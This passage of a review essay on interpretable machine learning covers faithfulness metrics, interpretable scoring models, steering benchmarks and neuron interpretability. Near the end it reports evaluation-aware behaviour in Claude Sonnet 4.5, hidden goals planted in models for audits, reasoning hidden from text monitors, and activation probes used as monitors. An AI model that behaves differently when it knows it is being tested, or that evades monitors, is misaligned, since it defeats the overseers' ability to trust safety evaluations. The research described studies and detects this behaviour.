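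Yet a counterfactual explanation might be that a loan applicant would have been approved if they were ten years younger. The paper acknowledges that such an explanation is completely faithful but doesn't help the applicant. A definition is therefore not enough to make a method mature in use or in effect, but it did make this fault easy to repair. Some researchers added constraints that rule out changes to age or race, and others produced sets of varied counterfactuals for people to choose from. By contrast, it isn't obvious what a repair to LIME's kernel width would have to achieve.

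A method can be useful without precise definitions. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier depended on the word "Posting", even without a theory of how to choose the right neighbourhood. A rough tool was enough to catch that gross error, but a bank that has to justify a refusal to a customer needs a better one.

Shanklin and colleagues use this case to argue that we should expect competing measures of faithfulness. An explanation that picks out two features might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would be sufficient to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which claim is meant, so people have to decide based on how they intend to use the explanation.

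In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The official guidance does not prescribe a method for choosing them. One of its examples compares the applicant with the average of people who only just passed, another with the average of all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a third approach. They group related features into factors, use Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and report those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues worked out the test of faithfulness that this procedure implies. They concluded that the purpose of these notices to applicants justifies some of the procedure's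 choices and leaves others open.

If they are right, a mature field could have several definitions of faithfulness, as long as its users had a good basis for choosing among them. The disagreement between metrics would then be weaker evidence of immaturity than Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest. The stronger evidence is that users often lack that basis. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties in their survey of researchers and practitioners.

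### Ten years of similar complaints

This view is about as old as LIME. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He considered whether they all shared an unwritten definition, but concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined and that the claims had a "quasi-scientific" character.

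Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. They also meant different things by a transparent model: one that a person can work through in full, one whose parts each make sense, or one whose training algorithm is well understood. Linear models have well-understood training algorithms, but one that needs hundreds of heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's accuracy can be harder to work through than the network, and its parts can make less sense. Lipton therefore rejected the common unqualified claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, and asked anyone making such a claim to define interpretability first. For post hoc methods, he wanted a stated objective and evidence that the method achieves it.

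In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) described a gap between the technical objectives that researchers optimise and the goals that users have. They proposed treating each method as a diagnostic for a narrow, well-defined problem, such as finding out whether a model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them, rather than for something as broad as "debugging". Researchers and users would define the problem together, select a method and then test whether it helped.

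People who think the foundations are missing disagree about what they should be. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as an average summarises data. Whoever invents the statistic then has to say which question people can use it to answer. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) uses causal reasoning as the foundation and takes reality, rather than the model, as the target. Moshkovitz and colleagues start with the people who will use the explanation and let its purpose depend on who they are.

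What they ask of their colleagues is more practical than a theory. Their checklist for papers has five points:

1. Define the goal precisely, with the intended use and users in mind.
2. Make claims that an experiment could refute.
3. Test faithfulness in a way that matches the stated goal.
4. Describe a concrete application, which "helps trust" is not.
5. Evaluate the method with people in its intended setting, or use a substitute that researchers have validated for that task.

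Lipton wanted much of this in 2016, which suggests that describing the problem has not been enough to change what researchers do. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that earlier work has met each point separately, though perhaps no single paper meets them all. Srinivas admits that the authors' own papers don't always do so, and treats only the second point as close to compulsory. Meeting all five would take longer than proposing another method, so Moshkovitz and colleagues also want conference reviewers to credit a well-posed problem or a careful evaluation, even in a paper with no new method.

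## The view that interpretable models should replace explanations of black boxes

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to make explanations of black boxes more rigorous. One of their co-authors, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, has argued since 2018 that high-stakes decisions about parole, credit or treatment mostly don't need black boxes. She reasons that any explanation of a black box must differ from it somewhere, and that there is usually no need to accept that risk. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments, a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box. Rudin expects such a model to exist because of the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate on the same data.

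### What an explanation leaves out

If an explanation matched a black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with 90% of a model's predictions is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge using the model can't tell whether the defendant in court is in that 10%.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a score based only on those two could appear to depend on race.

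This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the model, as LIME's linear fit does. SHAP only divides credit for a prediction among the input features, which does not require reproducing the model. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view that they are statistics.

A summary still doesn't let anyone check the calculation. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

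### One person's score

RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, produced a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison. The last column shows its use for a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance.

| Condition | Points | This person |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 | 0 |
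| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), which gives 73.1% for a score of 2, 11.9% for a score of −1 and 95.3% for a score of 4. If a clerk had typed the age as 42, the score would have been 0 and the risk 26.9%, and anyone with the file could find the mistake. A judge can also see that the current charge isn't on the list and weigh it separately.

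The RiskSLIM algorithm chose the points on the card, although the card looks handmade. It assigns each feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10. To choose them, it minimises the logistic regression loss plus a penalty for each feature with a nonzero score, which keeps the list short. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression is easier but tends to give a less accurate score.

CORELS, a related algorithm, finds short lists of rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules, so with λ = 0.01 an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The list's error rates were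 similar to those of COMPAS. This reflects poorly on COMPAS but is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. Suppose this set contains a complex model f and every model whose predictions are within a distance δ of f's. Suppose also that every complex model has a simple model within δ of it. Then the set contains a simple model that predicts about as well as f. If the set contains several such regions around different complex models, and the regions don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each region.

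Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give a formal version of this argument. It holds "under suitable assumptions", and those assumptions can fail. By "simple" they mean only that the model comes from a smaller class, such as polynomials of lower degree, so a person may still be unable to understand it. The set of almost equally accurate models is difficult to measure directly, so they suggest checking whether many different algorithms perform equally well, though they only hypothesize that this indicates a large set.

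Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set of near-best models might often be large. Data are noisy when the same inputs can have different outcomes, as when two people with identical records leave prison and only one is arrested again. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts use simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the set also tends to be large when cases with different outcomes lie far apart in the data.

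The argument also depends on how noisy the problem is. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts noisy problems with image recognition, where a photograph of a chair is always a photograph of a chair. Rudin writes that neural networks dominate vision and language but "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

### What the comparisons find

According to the theory, an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but confirming this for a given task requires comparing models. In recent comparisons, the interpretable model is often an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that includes terms for some pairs of features. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

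Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared how well ten models identified people who had ever had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. The EBM scored within 0.001 of the best model, and plain logistic regression within 0.004. Removing two features that were probably consequences of a heart diagnosis, such as having had a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model.

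The EBM also made a fault easier to see. At a single cut-off, it detected 89.0% of heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. Editing its curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. However, using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced the gap nearly as much in a black box, so the repair didn't require an interpretable model.

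Results are more mixed across a wider range of tasks. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ranked 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The EBM's best version scored 1292, above random forests at 1201 and linear models at 919, but well below the leading neural network at 1569. With that lead, the neural network would be expected to win about 83% of comparisons with the EBM. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, which varied greatly:

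| Task | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack | AUC, higher is better | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Credit default | AUC, higher is better | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Food delivery time | Error, lower is better | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.36 |
| Aerofoil noise | Error, lower is better | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

The first row comes from Bin Tareaf and colleagues and the others from TabArena. The EBM performs almost as well as the best model on the first three tasks, but its error on aerofoil noise is 80% higher than the best model's. This fits Rudin's theory, since wind-tunnel measurements should be much less noisy than data on whether people repay loans.

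Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". The type of interpretable model matters, though. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 out of 1, a decision tree 0.93 and the black box XGBoost 0.97. Rudin (2025) similarly argues that people who see a trade-off often have only linear models or older decision trees in mind. But on another *XNNTab* dataset, the same three models scored 0.22, 0.45 and 0.64, so neither logistic regression nor the decision tree was adequate.

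Analysts may have to try several interpretable methods. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, although the EBM had a slight edge. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra time, arguing that a flawed model in a high-stakes setting costs more than an analyst's time.

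*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers evidence for keeping the black box. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data. Predictors built from the black box's explanations came close to the black box, which suggests that users could keep its accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would show. However, a judge can't determine from a small average gap whether the explanation is right about one defendant.

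### Readable models at work

Credit scoring has the longest record of comparisons between interpretable models and black boxes. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. The statistician Leo Breiman, who had argued that accuracy generally requires complexity, dismissed this as an exception. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

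Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe linear and logistic models as still important reference points for regulators and lenders, but their tests show why that could change. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 ranked best on average among 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Both are neural networks trained on large collections of other tables before they are applied to the lender's data. The gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults were rare. Rudin's remark that neural networks had made little difference on noisy problems now looks too strong, though a better average rank can still mean a small gain in accuracy.

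Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems, many of which they built by hand. RiskSLIM helped build a World Health Organization questionnaire that screens adults for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, after one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build the score by hand.

Rudin came to this view while working on New York City's power grid, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression on the team's messy records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions, a benefit that comparing methods on a fixed dataset does not measure.

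The history of criminal justice is less encouraging. A parole score from 1928 gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Anyone could read the score and see the prejudice, but that did not remove it. Rudin noted in 2018 that evidence that simple models could be equally accurate had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary scores.

### Images, text and language models

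Many important models don't use tabular data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the general objection that many real problems have no adequate interpretable model, and that doctors arguably have a duty to use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To classify a bird, the network might match its head to a typical blue jay's head and its feathers to typical blue jay feathers, then add up the weighted similarities for each species. The network computes its prediction from these similarities, and its accuracy was close to that of the original network. People can see which parts matched, but the earlier layers, which they can't interpret, still determine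 what counts as similar.

No comparable design exists for large language models. In a 2026 position paper that Rudin signed, Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models "when feasible" but acknowledge that many modern models have no known readable form, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available. This limits Rudin's programme but doesn't contradict the Rashomon argument, which was always weakest for problems with little noise. Her case against black boxes remains strongest for noisy tabular data, including the data behind most credit scores and many clinical risk scores.

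### Readable models that nobody can read

Even on tabular data, the most accurate models described as "readable" may not be easy to read. Rudin's 2025 paper describes a simple model as one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The EBM in the heart attack comparison had 37 features, and so up to 37 curves, plus any pairwise terms. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise surfaces in such models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. *No silver bullet* goes further, arguing that interpretable models need explanations of their own. Data scientists can also misread interpretable models.

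To restore readability, Koike forces every pairwise surface into a simple hill-like shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. Restoring readability therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, and comparisons that use the full EBM understate that loss. The loss would matter little for the heart attack data, since even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model.

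### Models that companies keep secret

A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a rule that customers could apply for free. Rudin regards this as the one obstacle that better algorithms can't remove. Some companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower.

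Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, perhaps with a lump-sum payment to whoever develops the public model. The weaker one would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from useful work.

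The stricter rule also depends on what "equally well" means. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a margin of 0.005 in AUC before they ran their tests, and the EBM fell within that margin. It would also do so on TabArena's credit data, where it trails by 0.002, but a bank with millions of borrowers might consider even that difference large enough to matter.

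## The view that interpretability should be judged by what it lets people do

Rudin's programme offers little to people who work with large language models, because nobody knows how to build a readable one. They have to study existing models, and they already have plenty of methods for doing so. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field needs a standard of success more than new methods. They propose actionability, the extent to which an insight about a model leads to a concrete decision or change outside interpretability research.

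Moshkovitz and colleagues exempted research on network internals that aims at scientific understanding. Orgad and colleagues would track actionability in that research too, although they don't expect every paper to be useful immediately.

### Concreteness and validation

For Orgad and colleagues, an insight can be a finding about how a model represents its inputs, an account of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies the model's behaviour. An action is a decision that someone makes because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. A decision to retrain a model does not count, even if an explanation supports it, when the developer was going to retrain the model anyway.

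Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action. Some say only that their findings "could inform safety research", while others give exact specifications with implementation details. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps. It is low if nobody has tried the action, and high if someone has systematically measured its effects on something that matters outside interpretability.

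Orgad and colleagues cite work from 2021 as an example that is low on both concreteness and validation. It described certain layers of a language model as a memory of keys and values but recommended no particular action. Other researchers later used that description to design methods that insert or correct facts by editing some of a model's weights, without retraining the whole model. These methods are high on both dimensions because their inventors specified what to change and then tested the edited models. Some proposals for checking a scientific model before people trust its predictions are concrete but unvalidated.

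Research on loan decisions already uses "actionable" more narrowly, to describe explanations that an applicant can act on, such as counterfactuals. Orgad and colleagues include actions by developers, doctors and regulators, and they count both better models and better-informed people as outcomes.

### Why little of the research meets the standard

Orgad and colleagues blame incentives first. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them not actionable enough.

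Research practices also create barriers. Many studies use small models and examine only the next token (word fragment) the model will produce, whereas people use language models to write long answers. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve".

Other barriers appear when someone tries to use a method at work. The user needs to know a lot about how networks work internally, and most methods require access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private for their most powerful models. The output may also be in terms that don't help the user. For example, a developer can do little with the finding that layers 7 and 9 interact.

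Orgad and colleagues, like Moshkovitz and colleagues, offer a checklist that includes a clear goal, a known audience and a concrete use. They add that researchers should, where possible, carry out the proposed action themselves, on large models and realistic data. Their last item defines success as beating standard alternatives, holding up across models and settings, leaving the model's other abilities intact and producing explanations that the audience can use.

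The standard alternatives for a language model are prompting (writing instructions for it) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples). This is the hardest item on the list because neither requires any understanding of the network.

### Choosing the task first

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar position after a disappointing year. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, it explained its change in approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

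The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a network's activations with a given number of active patterns. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what the improvement let people do. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from these patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, and this was mostly false. It then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

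Under the new approach, a project starts from a goal called a "North Star", such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. For example, they might try to suppress a behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. The team also allows curiosity-driven projects, but aims to spend about two weeks exploring before looking for a proxy task to check the result.

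A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

The team warns that people can optimise for a proxy until it no longer tracks the real goal. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

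The two proposals differ in scope. Google DeepMind's team wants artificial general intelligence to go well and chooses its tasks for that purpose. Orgad and colleagues also give credit for a more accurate medical model or a cheaper training run.

### Steering a model against simply asking it

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. It is a good test of actionability because it can be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, which can do the same job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

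They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, using automatically written descriptions of patterns that sparse autoencoders had found. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

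score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making the model write incoherently about the bridge.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
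|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for steering and detection | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the pattern with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
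| Linear probe | Uses the direction that best separates the two classes | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best way to get these models to mention a concept such as a bridge, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Sparse autoencoders did badly at both steering the models and detecting concepts. Even a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts far better, with an AUC of 0.914.

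The results are only partly unfavorable to interpretability. Wu and colleagues treated LoReFT, which came second, as a fine-tuning method, but Orgad and colleagues point out that interpretability findings inspired it. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at producing one, which shows that being able to detect a concept in a network's activations does not give people a way to control it.

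### Results from 2026

Wu and colleagues had suspected that poor descriptions of the patterns partly explained the autoencoders' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched each tag to patterns that were active on posts with that tag and rarely on others, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. With labels from several of the sites, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

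That comparison is rough, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that fitted the patterns well, and prompting also scored higher on those concepts than it had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with these patterns as "controlled damage" to the model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, produced a larger change by studying what a prompt does inside the network. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. Common steering methods add the same amount to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte instead used the rule

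a′ = a + α · max(0, w·a + b) · z

where a is the activation at one token, z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The middle factor uses learned values w and b to decide how much steering that token receives. They applied the rule at every layer and trained it to reproduce the prompt's effects.

On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. It meets the standard that Orgad and colleagues set, because an observation about a network's internals led to a specific design that beat the obvious alternative. But the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

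The advantage did not carry over to every task. On instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have, prompting the larger model worked 85.7% of the time, and the best steering method worked 71.9%. Results on three other models were mixed. Using prompting and steering together was better than prompting alone, reaching 93.1% on the larger Gemma model. Steering may therefore be more valuable as a supplement to prompting than as a replacement.

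### Finding the part that does the work

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing whether researchers have correctly identified how a model performs a task, which a steering score doesn't show. The benchmark's four tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary.

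One half of the benchmark concerns circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that performs a task within the network. To test one, the researchers leave it alone and replace everything outside it with the values the network would have had on a different input. They then measure m, how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the one that fits the other input. The circuit's faithfulness is

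f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that they have replaced every component. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75.

Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Its score is the average distance between f and 1 over that range, so zero is best. Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. It scored 0.03 on the apple sentences in GPT-2, a small early language model, and 0.22 on the harder science questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

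The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular concept. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can copy those values from the second sum into the first, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1, the averages over all layers and the results at the best layer were:

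| What the method uses | Average | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with knowledge of the concept | 54% | 65% |
| Selected neurons | 47% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder patterns | 38% | 55% |

The autoencoder patterns were no better than plain neurons, and even the best method failed about a third of the time. Some failures may mean that the model doesn't add the way people do at school.

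Researchers have since improved on these baselines. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for locating circuits, and that more flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better at locating concepts.

Mueller and colleagues take their results as evidence of real progress in the field. The results are good evidence of technical maturity, since they separate methods that work from methods that don't. They are weaker evidence of actionability, because the methods are compared only with other interpretability methods and nobody has to use a circuit after finding it.

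### What has changed inside companies

The best-documented use of interpretability in an AI company was in a safety audit. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's usual tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. According to the Google DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

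This changed the conclusion of the audit, since Anthropic could no longer take the 0% at face value. A change to the release decision would be stronger evidence of actionability. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because altering activations can have side effects. The Google DeepMind team thinks a core problem in such work is verifying that a behaviour depended on the model recognising the test.

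The audit also supports the team's preference for simple methods. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, despite years of work on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for tying research to measurable tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

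One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and the team has put significant effort into helping them. Most clearly, two leading laboratories have decided to redirect their interpretability teams towards practical results.

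Monitoring is the most direct way to use a model's internals to make a decision. A probe can check activations while a deployed model is answering, and if it raises an alert, the company can block the answer or send it to a person for review. The Google DeepMind team describes probes as cheap and effective monitors, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations. By the standard of actionability, a monitor should be judged by how many harmful answers it stops that a text filter would miss, and by how many harmless ones it blocks.

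Interest in interpretability has spread to banks. In the October 2026 podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts from Barclays discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The published summary includes no example of a decision that the method has changed, so the podcast is better evidence of interest than of practical effect.

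Some of the clearest changes came from research outside safety. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics team that estimated which training demonstrations were harming its robot's performance, and achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. Other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such successes make up a relatively small share of the literature.

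### Are single neurons meaningful?

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network they should try to understand. Neurons seemed the natural choice until researchers found some that respond to unrelated concepts, a problem sparse autoencoders are meant to address. The most famous of these neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

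In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that much of the field, himself included, misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. Ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata offers his wider claim about networks as a working hypothesis.

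His colleagues followed with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at once, and that people can describe what neurons do and predict when they will be active.

Work at Anthropic gives partial support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 pushes the model towards "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its effect on the output makes sense. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts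 are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

Three months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, had described neurons very differently. They wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron can help with different concepts in different contexts and still rarely mix two of them at once. But the 1% figure is not enough for a researcher who wants to read a network like a computer program, with one meaning for each part.

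Researchers also disagree about sparsity, or how few neurons a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons for each token in the parts of a model that they pruned, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Because the largest model has so many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction of a large model could require examining a great many of them.

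It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to the most powerful commercial models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the architectures of these models are not public.

Researchers can compare the actionability of neurons with that of the alternatives without first settling what neurons mean. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for safety tasks in open models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no extra training, so they could be a good first tool even where a trained classifier is more accurate.

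Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone deciding whether to publish such a model's weights would want to know this.

### Exploratory science needs time

The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. The field's history gives his view some support. The work on keys and values contained no recommendations for action, yet others built editing methods on it. Research on induction heads, components that help a language model pick up patterns from its prompt, influenced the design of the Mamba architecture. A reviewer who required an immediate use might have rejected both lines of work.

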